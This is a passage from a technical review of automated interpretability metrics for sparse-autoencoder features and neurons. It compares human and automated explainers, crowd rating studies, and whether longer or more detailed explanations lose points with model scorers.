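In the other version, the scores are too easy to get. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, tested on the same items, and falls to that rule's level or below when the scorer gets a shuffled explanation. Chen leans toward this reading for how high the scores are but not for how features rank, having found no proof that clues in the test items change the ranking.

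Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get scores similar to those from trained networks. This casts doubt on treating a high score as a sign of learned computation. It casts less doubt on the explanations themselves, because a random network may have simple features, such as ones that fire on a single word, whose explanations are accurate and so score well.

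Explanations of different quality could nearly tie if the scorer gets easy credit for test items it can answer from clues alone. Suppose the scorer answers a share $q$ of the items correctly this way, and its answers to the rest depend on the explanation. The measured difference between two explanations is then the real difference multiplied by $1-q$. If $q$ were 0.8, a real difference of 10 points would appear as 2 points.

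But the experts' scores limit how large $q$ can have been. If their explanations did no worse than chance on the items that clues did not settle, their score was at least $q+(1-q)/2$. Given their actual scores, $q$ was at most about 0.16 on detection and 0.18 on fuzzing. This assumes that the scorer relied on clues equally for every explainer, which may not be true. Still, easy credit is a poor explanation of the experts' deficit, and the gap is too large for noise to be a good one.

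### What each reading predicts

Five tests would help tell the readings apart. Some of the predictions depend on blind ratings, where the raters don't know which explainer wrote each explanation.

An experiment could give human experts the score as feedback on their explanations. If the metric is the limit, the experts will learn what the scorer can use, cut the rest and catch up, but blind raters will prefer their earlier versions. If the features are the limit, the experts may also catch up, but they won't get past the ceiling. If the experts catch up, the ratings are needed to tell these two readings apart.

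**Lengthening explanations with true detail** separates the same two readings more clearly. A scorer that can't handle qualifications will give longer explanations lower scores, and one whose predictions don't depend on the extra detail will give them the same scores. If scores plateau because features have several patterns, describing more of them should raise the score, as in the formula above. The score for a feature with no pattern would not rise.

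If the features are the limit, switching to cleaner ones should raise every competent explainer's score. If the scorer can't use detailed explanations, the experts should still score lower on the new features.

**Adding search.** Scores can rise with more search under both the metric reading and the explainer reading, so a rise alone doesn't show which is right. Noise can also cause a rise. If an explainer writes 25 equally good explanations and their scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score will exceed the average by about 6 points, and the gain will disappear on new passages. Choi and colleagues guarded against this in their comparison with a human expert by choosing explanations on one set of passages and scoring them on another.

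Shuffling explanations between features will lower scores only slightly if scores are easy to earn without reading the explanation. On the other readings, it should lower them a lot, with two exceptions. McCann's argument implies a small drop when the swap is between similar features. The drop should also be small for features with no short explanation, since their own explanations hardly predicted anything.

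| Test | Metric is the limit | Features are the limit | Explainers are the limit | Scores too noisy | Scores too easily earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans see the score | They catch up; blind ratings fall | They catch up, then stop at the ceiling | They catch up, and more rounds bring further gains | Gains shrink on fresh passages | Little change |
| Longer, with true detail | Scores fall or stay flat | Scores rise for features with several patterns | Scores rise if the detail is a new finding | No more change than from rewording | Little change |
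| Different features | Experts' deficit persists | All explainers' scores move together | Stronger explainers keep their lead | Differences depend on the passages sampled | Scores stay high even for features with no pattern |
| More search | Scores may rise; blind ratings don't | Scores stop at the same level for every explainer | Scores and blind ratings both rise | Gains shrink on fresh passages | Little room for gains |
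| Shuffled explanations | Large drop, but small between similar features | Large drop, but small for features with no short explanation | Large drop, larger for better explainers | Clear drop on average, erratic for single features | Small drop |

### Which readings can hold together

The three gaps in the equation add up, so the feature, the scorer and the explainer can each cause part of a shortfall, and different causes can matter for different features. Kim and colleagues based their diagnostic categories on this point, objecting that a low score mixes failures of the SAE with failures of the explainer. Their categories include noisy activation, explanations that missed a shared surface pattern, such as a common word ending, and explanations that missed a shared topic or tone. A better explainer could fix either of these omissions, but not noisy activation.

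For any single feature, though, the feature reading and the explainer reading conflict. The explainer reading implies that a short explanation exists but nobody has found it, while the feature reading implies that none exists. *SAGE* falls between them, because using several explanations for a feature implies that one short explanation isn't enough.

Parkhamchuk and Payne combine the metric and feature readings, which partly conflict. They required the experts to cover most of a feature's activations in one or two brief sentences, and they believe the experts succeeded. If so, those features have short explanations that are mostly true, and the low scores come from a flaw in the scorer. If the features have no such explanations, the experts can't have succeeded. Both readings could hold for different features, or for the same feature if a short explanation covers most of its activations and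 the rest follow no pattern, but the same low score can't count in full as evidence for both.

The metric reading and the explainer reading differ on what a higher score means. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator, which is trained on descriptions, may learn links between wording and activations that no person would recognise, and so give higher scores to descriptions that people find harder to interpret. Both readings can be true if scores rise with quality among poor explanations but not among good ones. Showing this would require measuring quality without using the score.

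Doubts about the evidence are compatible with all the other readings and only remove scores as grounds for believing them. Noise and easy credit are also largely separate problems. A rule that ignores the explanation gives the same answers every time, so scores earned that way could be perfectly steady. Chanin makes the general point that an arbitrary but repeatable function would pass a test for low noise. Averaging over more features and more samples of passages would reduce noise but not easy credit.

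## Human and automated explainers compared on equal terms

The human experts in the 2026 experiment fell far behind two automated explainers, but they wrote for a different goal and apparently without seeing any scores. Other studies have compared people with automated explainers too, and the results go both ways. To attribute a difference in scores to the explainers themselves, a comparison has to be matched, which means that both sides get the same:

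1. evidence, meaning activating passages from the same part of the activation range and the same information about the feature's effect on the output;
2. tools, such as the ability to test new text or steer the model;
3. access to the score, using passages that do not appear in the final test;
4. number of attempts, or time;
5. goal, whether that is a high score or an explanation that suits a human reader;
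6. length limit.

Giving human and automated explainers the same number of attempts is usually fairer than giving them the same amount of time, because a model can write dozens of explanations in the minutes a person needs to read the examples.

### Human baselines from 2023 and 2024

In a 2023 comparison by Bills and colleagues, people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did, though OpenAI's announcement gives no figures. Contractors wrote the human explanations, and the team had earlier tried a baseline written by researchers. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current explainers.

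A method called SASC produced the opposite result on features of BERT, an older language model, where its explanations scored higher than human ones. According to Atkinson and Feucht, SASC summarises the short phrases that activate a feature most, then has a language model write new text that fits the summary. The score is how much the feature's activation rises on that text, in standard deviations. However, the same helper model wrote both the explanations and the test text, which raises the same concern as Haiku's double role.

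EleutherAI had a single annotator explain 35 features of a GPT-2 SAE, while models explained 350. If scores vary equally from feature to feature in both groups, the error bars on the average human score are about $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ times as wide as those on the average model score. EleutherAI concluded that the models' explanations were similar to the human ones, but cautioned that people do not always aim for a high score when they write explanations. Giving the models some of the information that a person might look up on Neuronpedia did not significantly raise their scores, so having more evidence is not always an advantage.

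The human baseline for MAIA, a 2024 agent that runs experiments on vision models, was closer to an equal comparison. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the human experts got the same prompt and programming interface as the agent. Both could retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images and edit existing ones. The interface had no scoring tool, so neither the experts nor the agent could adjust the wording of their explanations to suit the test.

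To test each explanation, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. Each neuron had three explanations (MAIA's, a human's and one from an older single-step method), which gave a pool of 42 prompts. For each explanation, another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. If the explanation was good, the neuron should activate strongly on images from the first set and weakly on those from the second. Experts explained a random quarter of the neurons, and MAIA's explanations were often on par with theirs.

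### An expert with access to the simulator

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce ran the most informative comparison for language models. Four experts first explained several random neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One of them, who was also an author of the paper, scored consistently higher than the others and went on to explain 100 more neurons.

The expert saw the same top-activating passages as the automated explainer, but not its explanations, and could score drafts with the simulator and revise them. The work took six hours, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron. The expert scored an average of 3.01 explanations per neuron, while the automated explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, wrote 25. The table gives the scores of each side's best explanations on fresh passages.

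| Simulator | Automated | Human | Paired t-test | Neurons where automated scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | p = 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | p = 0.02 | 65 of 100 |

Choi and colleagues added the prompted simulator because they had trained the fine-tuned one on explanations from a similar automated explainer, which might have favored explanations in that style. Human explanations scored on average about 90% as high as automated ones with either simulator, so there is little sign that the training caused the gap.

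The difference in the number of attempts could have produced the whole 0.06 difference in score. If each attempt's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 25 attempts will exceed the best of 3 by about $1.12\sigma$ on average, so a $\sigma$ of only 0.054 would be enough. The real spread may be much larger. In one example from Choi and colleagues, five sampled explanations of the same neuron scored from 0.01 to 0.86. However, the expert's attempts were revisions rather than random draws, so each one probably improved the score more than this model assumes.

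The automated explainer also had far more chance than the human expert to learn which explanations score well with the simulator. The researchers had fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring of 50 sampled explanations for each of 2,000 other neurons. For one neuron, both explanations identified the subject as reinforcement learning and differed mainly in their example words. The automated explanation scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, a bigger gap than the average across the 100 neurons.

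This comparison can't show whether people are better at describing weak activations, as Parkhamchuk and Payne believe their experts were. The human and automated explainers both worked from each neuron's strongest activations and were tested mostly on strong ones.

### Comparisons from 2026

In *C²R*, three annotators with high-school-level English acted as both explainer and judge. They worked on 30 latents from SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the same model Parkhamchuk and Payne used. Each annotator made 450 predictions about whether a latent would fire. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and the human and model scores correlated at 0.74.

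The match rate is the more useful number here. If a score is the share of correct predictions, two sets of predictions that agree 97.3% of the time can't differ by more than 2.7 percentage points in average score. So people who explained features and then applied the explanations did about as well as models doing both jobs. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's experiment, people wrote the explanations but a model applied them. That handover from person to model may explain the large human deficit, although the two studies also used different latents and tests.

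Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that an agent did about as well as a one-pass system across six tasks in a related problem. They studied circuits, which are groups of network components that together carry out a task, such as working out which of two people receives a gift. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, while the one-pass system wrote its explanation from a fixed set of experimental results. GPT-5 then tried to match each explanation to one that human researchers had published for the same circuit.

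This comparison could not show the automated systems outperforming people, because it used human explanations as the standard for scoring. Those explanations also had faults. Earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Claude could also recite at least one of the published circuits from memory. Memory did not fully account for the systems' performance, since both did much worse once more than 70% of the experimental results were random noise.

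Haklay and colleagues therefore added a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. A grouping of heads gets a high silhouette score (on a scale from −1 to 1) when swaps within a group change the output less than swaps between groups. Over the five tasks with results, the experts' groupings averaged 0.13, the agent's −0.01, the one-pass system's −0.03 and random groupings −0.24. The agent's best run beat the experts on three of the five tasks, but it was chosen from many runs by its score on this same test.

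The humans did better here on a measure that does not depend on a language model interpreting their prose. The test covers only how they grouped the heads, not how they described them, and teams of researchers had spent a good deal of time on the published analyses.

The table compares the studies on the six conditions. A question mark means it is unclear whether the two sides were matched. The table omits the OpenAI and SASC baselines because too little is clear about their conditions.

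| Study | Evidence | Tools | Score access | Attempts or time | Goal | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | ? | ? | ? | ? | Partly | ? |
| MAIA | Same | Same | Neither side | ? | Same | Same format |
| Choi and colleagues | Same | Same | Both sides | 3 against 25 attempts | Same | ? |
| *C²R* | Same | Same | ? | ? | Same | ? |
| Haklay and colleagues | Different | Similar | Neither side | Far more human time | Similar | ? |
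| Parkhamchuk and Payne, experts and agent | Similar | Similar | Agent only | ? | Different | Similar |

None of the studies clearly matches humans and automated explainers on all six conditions. In the three that match them on evidence, tools and goal, the humans do equally well or about 10% worse.

### People as judges

Judging explanations is a separate skill from writing them, and researchers often use human judges to check automated scores. In the 2023 OpenAI work, the worry was that an explanation might help the simulator through wording that means nothing to a person. Atkinson and Feucht report that people did prefer the explanations that scored well. They also report that simulators improved with size but had not reached human performance, so a person could still get more out of an explanation than the scorer could.

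Current models may be better judges than people on some questions. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), six graduate students rated explanations of 100 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B. The explanations were based on the text that activates a feature, the tokens it promotes, or both. The students' ratings broadly followed the automated scores, and the combined explanations did best. But the students rated token-based explanations lower than expected on how well they described a feature's effects on the output, and in a separate test a judge model outperformed the human annotators. The paper suggests that people struggle to notice subtle changes across many generated texts.

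Agreement between human and model judges can also sound stronger than it is. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o and human annotators rate the same 100 features, and the two ratings differed by less than 2 points for most of them. Two judges can be that close and still rank the features quite differently. *From Input to Output* takes the useful precaution of hiding the model judge's scores and reasons from the human raters so that these can't influence their ratings.

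### A crowd study of neuron explanations

The most careful work on human ratings concerns vision models. Earlier crowd studies measured only recall, because they showed people the images that activate a neuron most and asked whether an explanation fitted them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead asked raters whether each image contained the concept in the explanation, then correlated the answers with the neuron's activations over the whole dataset.

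Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per explanation, so the study used importance sampling. A cheap image model estimates how likely each image is to show the concept, and the method favours images on which both this estimate and the activation are unusually high. Each answer is weighted to correct for how likely its image was to be chosen. This reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. In the final version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), three raters each labelled 180 images per explanation at $0.004 a label, or $2.16 in total.

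Raters made errors on about 13% of labels, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. The study therefore uses the votes to estimate the probability that the concept is present. With a 13% error rate and a prior probability of 5%, three "yes" votes out of three imply a 94% chance that it is present. Two out of three imply only a 26% chance, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

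*Beyond Top Activations* warns that crowd workers lack specialist knowledge, so their ratings may favour simple explanations over complex ones. A short calculation shows how this could happen even if nobody prefers simplicity. Let $p$ be the share of images that contain the concept and $\eta$ the rate at which raters mislabel them. If errors are unrelated to the neuron's activation, a single rater's labels multiply the true correlation by

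$$(1-2\eta)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{p'(1-p')}},\qquad p'=p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta .$$

For a concept in 1% of images, the factor is 0.38 when raters get 5% of labels wrong and 0.21 when they get 13% wrong. An explanation that is harder to apply would therefore lose nearly half its measured correlation, even if it describes the neuron just as accurately. Combining several votes reduces the loss, but the study's method assumes the same error rate for every concept, so it can't remove the bias. The researchers also tried a version with varying error rates, and it did slightly worse overall.

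The results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. On 100 neurons from each of two vision models, Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, had the highest average correlation at 0.149. Two other methods that assign simple concepts scored 0.115 and 0.100. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models to write freer descriptions, scored 0.093 and 0.087. MAIA scored below the simpler methods despite its tools, and it cost $65 to $116 per 100 neurons. Its explanations were sometimes too specific, and sometimes it returned only "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could apply.

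A check without human raters partly supported the ranking. The researchers used each method's explanations to choose neurons to use as classifiers for new categories. On all three datasets, the neurons chosen using Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, one of the simple-concept methods, classified better than those chosen using Describe-and-Dissect. However, this check matches explanations to category names, so it may favour short labels too.

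The raters also often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which is read on the same scale as Cohen's, was 0.19 for one model's neurons and 0.27 for the other's. On a test with clearer concepts, it was 0.40 for crowd workers and 0.77 for three of the paper's authors. An automated judge was about as accurate as a purely human evaluation with 800 samples per neuron, so a small lay panel might not be more accurate than a model.

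Lay raters would be poorly suited to judging whether Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote better explanations. If crowd workers and Haiku both have trouble applying an explanation's qualifications, they will agree for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

### How much of the experts' deficit could be due to goal and feedback

The comparison by Choi and colleagues gives a rough upper estimate of how much the mismatched conditions mattered. With the same goal and access to the simulator, their expert reached about 90% of the automated score. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts got only 23% of Delphi's margin over chance on detection. At 90% of that margin, they would have scored about 81.6%, which is 3.5 points behind Delphi instead of 27.1. By this estimate, the mismatched conditions could account for roughly 24 of the 27 points.

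This is only an estimate of what is possible. Correlation on neurons and balanced accuracy on SAE latents are different scales, and Choi and colleagues chose their expert for high scores. The studies also used different scorers, which could account for part of the 24 points.

Missing feedback was probably not the main cause, because Delphi also had no feedback and still slightly outscored the agent, which did have feedback. Delphi had an indirect advantage because EleutherAI had used detection and fuzzing to compare ways of prompting its explainers. The experts had no equivalent preparation, and practice with the scorer might have taught them which phrasings it could use.

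The remaining factor is the goal, and part of its effect can be roughly estimated. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that about 15% of the features they looked at are output-centric. On one such feature, the expert explained the effect on the output and scored 30.5 points below Delphi on detection. If the experts lost that much on every output-centric feature, those features would account for about 4.6 points of the 27.1-point deficit. Most of the deficit would still have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the edge cases and qualifications that the experts had to include, or from the scorer's difficulty with human wording.

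Informal evidence suggests that people notice what a scorer rewards when they can see the scores. Some Neuronpedia users who wrote explanations with scores visible complained that an incorrect answer from GPT got more points and that a top-scoring explanation succeeded "by overgeneralizing". Another comment reported that typing a newline in the test easily produced high-scoring text. Experts who could see the scores might close much of the gap, but not necessarily by writing better explanations.

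### A comparison that would separate the causes

As an easy first step, human readers who know the field could do the detection test with the 27 existing sets of explanations, without knowing whether the experts, the agent or Delphi wrote each one. With 40 passages per feature, that is 3,240 judgments, or about nine hours at ten seconds each. If the experts' explanations work as well as Delphi's for these readers, the deficit comes from the model scorer; if they work as badly as they did for Haiku, it comes from the explanations themselves.

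A language model that sees no data about the feature could also shorten each expert explanation to the length of Delphi's. If the shortened versions score much higher, the experts had identified the right pattern and lost points because of their wording.

Separating the effect of the goal from the effect of feedback requires new explanations. Eight experts could first work without scores, writing half of their explanations to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's five criteria and half to score as well as possible on detection and fuzzing. The difference between the two sets would measure the effect of the goal before the experts had learned which explanations score well. Four experts would then receive scores, with a limit of five drafts per feature, while the other four continued without them, because experts may improve with practice alone. No expert should return to working without scores after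 seeing them, since what they had learned would carry over.

The agent and a one-pass explainer would work under the same two goals, with the same passages, draft limit and maximum length. The one-pass explainer would submit five independent samples instead of five revisions. For both people and models, the best draft would be selected on one set of passages and scored on a fresh set, using both Haiku and a model from another developer.

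The number of features depends on how much the effect varies. To detect an average difference of $\delta$ points with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, when the difference has a standard deviation of $s$ points across features, a study needs about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

features. If $s$ is 20, then 32 features are enough to detect a 10-point effect of the goal, well under half of the experts' deficit on detection. Comparing the experts who received scores with those who did not would take more, because individual experts differ as well.

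Other specialists should rate both the experts' first and final drafts blind. If the experts catch up with Delphi but the specialists prefer the experts' first drafts, that would suggest the metric is the limit. If the specialists prefer the final drafts, the scores helped the experts find real faults, and at least part of the original deficit came from weaker explanations.

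## Whether length and detail cost an explanation points

The evidence only partly supports the claim that detail lowers an explanation's score. Some detailed explanations did lose points with the scorer, but in other experiments longer explanations scored as well as shorter ones or slightly better. Parkhamchuk and Payne think their experts lost points for saying too much, even in one or two sentences, because a scorer that tries to predict activations from a detailed explanation "gets confused by the qualifications". If they are right, detection and fuzzing have an unintended length penalty, and an explainer scores higher by leaving out anything complicated it discovers about a feature.

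### Where the pressure for brevity comes from

The metric itself could include a penalty. If $S$ is an explanation's score and $L$ its length in words, the metric could report

$$S-\lambda L ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the deduction per word. The explainer's prompt can also set a word limit, which restricts what the explainer writes but doesn't change the scoring. The pressure that Parkhamchuk and Payne describe comes from neither of these. Length appears nowhere in the formula or the scorer's instructions, but longer explanations score lower because the scorer makes more mistakes when it applies them.

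No widely used metric or training objective appears to explicitly penalize an explanation for its length. The four common scores have no such penalty, since correlation, balanced accuracy and AUROC depend only on the scorer's predictions.

Word limits are common, though models follow them loosely. Van der Ben and colleagues told their explainers to answer in one or two sentences by default. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set a 15-word limit, but the explanations averaged 23 words.

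Some training objectives may even favour length. In *SAEExplainer*, a language model writes several passages to fit each candidate explanation, and the candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of them produces. One trained explanation, for a feature in Gemma-2-9B, named the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular Flutter file, the "Zone" class and the terms "async" and "Future". A passage that mentioned nearly all of these produced an activation of 135.5, above the feature's listed maximum of 80.6. Neuronpedia's vaguer explanation, about web development and programming syntax, produced 0.

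The longer explanation is clearly more useful, but the reward doesn't show which of its terms matter. Suppose each term an explainer lists has an independent 20% chance of triggering the feature. An explanation with one term then succeeds 20% of the time, and one with six terms succeeds 74% of the time, even if five of the six are irrelevant.

### A 3-word and a 20-word explanation

An invented example shows how an explicit penalty differs from an unintended one. A 3-word explanation covers 90% of the passages that activate a feature and none of the others, so its balanced accuracy is ½(0.90 + 1) = 0.95. A 20-word explanation is fully correct and scores 1.00. With a perfect scorer, the shorter explanation wins only if the deduction for 17 extra words exceeds the 0.05 difference in score:

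$$\lambda>\frac{1.00-0.95}{20-3}\approx 0.003 .$$

If the scorer misapplies the longer explanation, wrongly rejecting 15% of the activating passages and wrongly accepting 5% of the others, that explanation's score falls to ½(0.85 + 0.95) = 0.90. The shorter explanation then scores higher, even without an explicit penalty for length.

This result depends on the scorer handling the short explanation better. Let $a$ be the rate at which it answers "no" when an explanation applies, and $b$ the rate at which it answers "yes" when the explanation doesn't apply. If these errors are unrelated to the feature's activation, an explanation that deserves a balanced accuracy of $B$ will get

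$$\frac12+(1-a-b)\left(B-\frac12\right).$$

With the same $a$ and $b$ for every explanation, all scores move toward 0.5 but keep their order.

| Scorer | 3-word explanation | 20-word explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Same errors on both | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Errors on the longer one only | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A generally poor scorer therefore doesn't penalise detail. The ranking reverses only if the scorer applies the detailed explanation less accurately than the shorter one, but the difference can be small. In this example, an average error rate above 5% on the longer explanation is enough.

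### Features 1, 7 and 44

Feature 1 is the clearest case in the 2026 experiment of a more detailed explanation scoring lower. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The expert's longer explanation scored 59%.

The content of the expert's explanation can't account for the gap. Every passage containing "so far" fits both explanations, and the expert's only adds two more phrases. A scorer that applied both correctly would identify at least as many activating passages with the expert's version. It would make extra mistakes only on non-activating passages containing "thus far" or "to date", which should be rare in random text. Yet if half the test passages activated the feature, a score of 59% means that Claude Haiku 4.5, the scorer, marked activating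 passages as matches only 18 percentage points more often than the others. With Delphi's explanation, the difference was 95 points.

So Haiku misapplied an explanation that was correct or very close to correct. The expert's explanation has 21 words and Delphi's has 4, but length may not be the cause. The extra phrases make the explanation broader, so they aren't really qualifications.

The phrasing of the expert's explanation may also have lowered its score. Van der Ben and colleagues' detection prompt, modelled on Delphi's procedure, tells the scorer to expect a feature of text such as "male pronouns". They also told their explainers not to begin with phrases like "This feature activates on", but the expert's explanation begins in much that way. Their tests found detection fairly robust to rewording, though the same model wrote and scored the rewordings.

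Two more detection runs on feature 1 would help separate these causes. One could test a plain nine-word rewrite of the expert's explanation, "the phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'". The other could test Delphi's explanation padded to 21 words without adding any conditions. If the rewrite scored about 97% and padding didn't change Delphi's score, the problem would be the wording of the expert's explanation, not its length or coverage.

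Feature 7 is weaker evidence for a length penalty, although the expert's score was much lower. The explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate when tested by hand. If the explanation had only confused the scorer, the scores would be close to 50%. On 200 passages, 30.5% is more than five standard errors below chance, so Haiku must have answered "yes" more often for passages that don't activate the feature than for those that do. Perhaps random fragments of web text look more nonstandard than the activating passages. The explanation may also have fitted the examples the expert tried but not the test passages. The agent had trouble with this feature too. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, and its final explanation scored 73.1% on embedding, 14.4 points below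 the agent's average.

Feature 44 is one of the audit's readability failures. Delphi's explanation used 89 words to list day-of-week markers and time-range tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise the pattern as "temporal information in formal event announcements" and say the shorter version has 14 words, although the phrase they quote has six. They report no scores for either version, so this case doesn't show that length lowers the score.

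Delphi's overall results suggest that length and detail don't lower an explanation's score much. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the agent's explanations were typically shorter than Delphi's, which tended to list tokens and activation values. Delphi still scored 2.2 points higher on average. The difference is too small to show that longer explanations do better, but if there were a heavy penalty on length, Delphi should have scored lower than the agent.

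Short explanations can also score badly. Two five-word explanations of different features got very different detection scores: "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95%, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39%. Function words, such as "the" and "of", occur in almost every English passage, so the second explanation does little to help a scorer identify the passages that activate the feature. The expert's explanation of feature 11, an output-centric feature, used about ten words to describe the feature as anticipating a token related to applications. That explanation lost points on detection because of its content, not its length.

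### Experiments that changed the word limit

Comparing explanations from different explainers does not isolate the effect of length, because the explanations also differ in other ways. Two experiments from 2026 kept the explainers the same and changed only the length limit.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested the effect of length as a side check. One of their two explainers, GPT-4o-mini, tended to write longer explanations than the other, Gemini Flash, and they wanted to know whether this affected the comparison. They capped explanations from both at ten words and scored them on around 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

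The paper's account of the results is inconsistent. According to the text, the cap reduced both simulation and detection scores on Apertus-8B and had little effect on Pythia-160M. According to the caption of the accompanying chart, only simulation scores fell, while detection and fuzzing scores hardly changed. The paper's table of mean scores can't show which version is correct, because it has one row per explainer and doesn't separate capped from uncapped runs.

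Neither version reports that the cap raised any score. If the scorer penalised length as such, cutting explanations to ten words should have raised scores. The fall in simulation scores also makes sense, because simulation requires a predicted strength from 0 to 10, and a longer explanation has room to describe what makes the activation stronger. Longer explanations had less chance to score better in detection. The positive examples there were the ten passages that activate each feature most, so a clause about weaker activations could not have raised the score.

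Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to an SAE's total activation were harder to explain than the rest. To check whether their 15-word limit on explanations was the cause, they generated new explanations for 2,240 features from 28 SAEs, with limits of 15, 30 and 60 words.

Their test also differs from detection. The scorer reads an explanation and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks the passages by how strongly they should activate the feature. The score is the share of trials in which the scorer gets the whole order right. Random guessing would score one in six, or 16.7%.

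| Word limit | Actual mean length | Ranking accuracy | Gain per added word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% | |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% | 0.26 points |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% | 0.20 points |

The word limit quadrupled, but the explanations grew only about 50% longer. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which Zhang and Wang call a modest general benefit. They give confidence intervals for the difference between groups of features but not for this overall rise. They also raised the cap on generated tokens from 40 to 160 along with the word limit. The lowest cap may have cut off some explanations mid-sentence, so part of the gain could come from letting them finish.

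The score rose by at most about 0.0026 per added word, on a scale from 0 to 1. An explicit per-word penalty $\lambda$ above that would have reversed the ranking of the three settings, so even a seemingly negligible penalty could have hidden the improvement.

In the same paper, features with low scores had longer explanations on average than features with high scores. The averages were 23.9 and 22.3 words among the features that contribute most activation, and 23.3 and 22.1 among those that contribute least. This negative correlation is poor evidence of a length penalty because it is across different features, and a feature with a messy pattern may both need more words and be harder to predict. When Zhang and Wang gave the same features longer explanations, scores went up.

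### Which details earn points

Together, the two experiments are evidence against a general penalty on length. A detail's effect on the score seems to depend on whether it is relevant to the test and whether the scorer can apply it.

Zhang and Wang tested the first condition on 80 synthetic features, each with a known rule for when it activates strongly, moderately or not at all. They wrote two explanations of comparable length for each feature. One was correct, and the other swapped the strong and moderate cases, so both made the same predictions about whether the feature activates. The ranking test gave the correct explanation the higher score for all 80 features. A test that predicts strength on a numbered scale did so for 67, and none of the yes-or-no tests did so for more than 22.

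The yes-or-no tests often produced ties, as one would expect. The version modelled on fuzzing also scored the wrong explanation higher for at least 41 of the 80 features, a figure that follows from the results Zhang and Wang report with a tie counted as half a win. The reason isn't clear. An expert who correctly describes what makes a feature fire more strongly should not expect a higher fuzzing score for it.

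The type of test also affects whether an explanation should err on the side of detail. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) distinguishes tests that use existing passages, such as detection, from tests in which a model writes new passages to fit the explanation. Slightly broad explanations score well on existing passages, as in the "stop" example, while slightly narrow ones score well on new passages because everything the model writes will activate the feature. Adding a condition that excludes a few real cases therefore lowers an explanation's detection score but may raise its score on the other kind of test. This fits the contrast between Delphi's four-word explanation of feature 1 and the long list of Dart terms from *SAEExplainer*, which learned from activations on newly written passages.

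The same paper offers a way to keep detail without using many words. Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write explanations in a small formal language. The language has separate symbols for an exact string, for all the forms of a word and for a category such as colours. It can combine these in sequence, as alternatives or within a stated context. One feature's ordinary explanation was about the sequence 54 indicating a year, a time or some other number. In the formal language, this became `[:symbol 54:]`. Feature 1 in the 2026 experiment could be written as three exact strings joined by "or".

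Boggust and colleagues compared this formal language with two standard methods on features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 features per layer. The median explanation was 41 characters long in the formal language, against 55 and 139 for the other two methods. They report that its accuracy was on a par with ordinary language, though their statistical tests support this more firmly for some measures than for others. On detection, for instance, they could show that the formal language was no worse for one of the three sets of SAEs, but couldn't show this for the other two. It did outscore the method with the 55-character median on several tests, including detection and fuzzing on two of the three sets. The extra length of the 139-character explanations seems to have been mostly wording that didn't improve their scores.

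### The case for brevity

Short explanations are useful even if detail earns points, because people have to read them, often hundreds at a time, and an 89-word list of tokens is slow to check. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI systems, conciseness is one of the most common proxies for how easily people understand an explanation, but only tests with people can establish whether they do understand it. Crowd raters in such tests may be biased towards simple explanations because these are easier to apply.

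A length limit also guards against memorisation. If an explanation can be long enough, the explainer can list the tokens in its examples, which describes those examples well without stating what they have in common. A short explanation has to generalise, although it may generalise too far.

The theoretical argument is that understanding something means being able to describe it briefly. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) puts this in terms of regularity: the more structure a model captures, the shorter the description of the data becomes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the same principle, called minimum description length, to explanations of neural networks. They split the cost of describing a network's behaviour into two parts:

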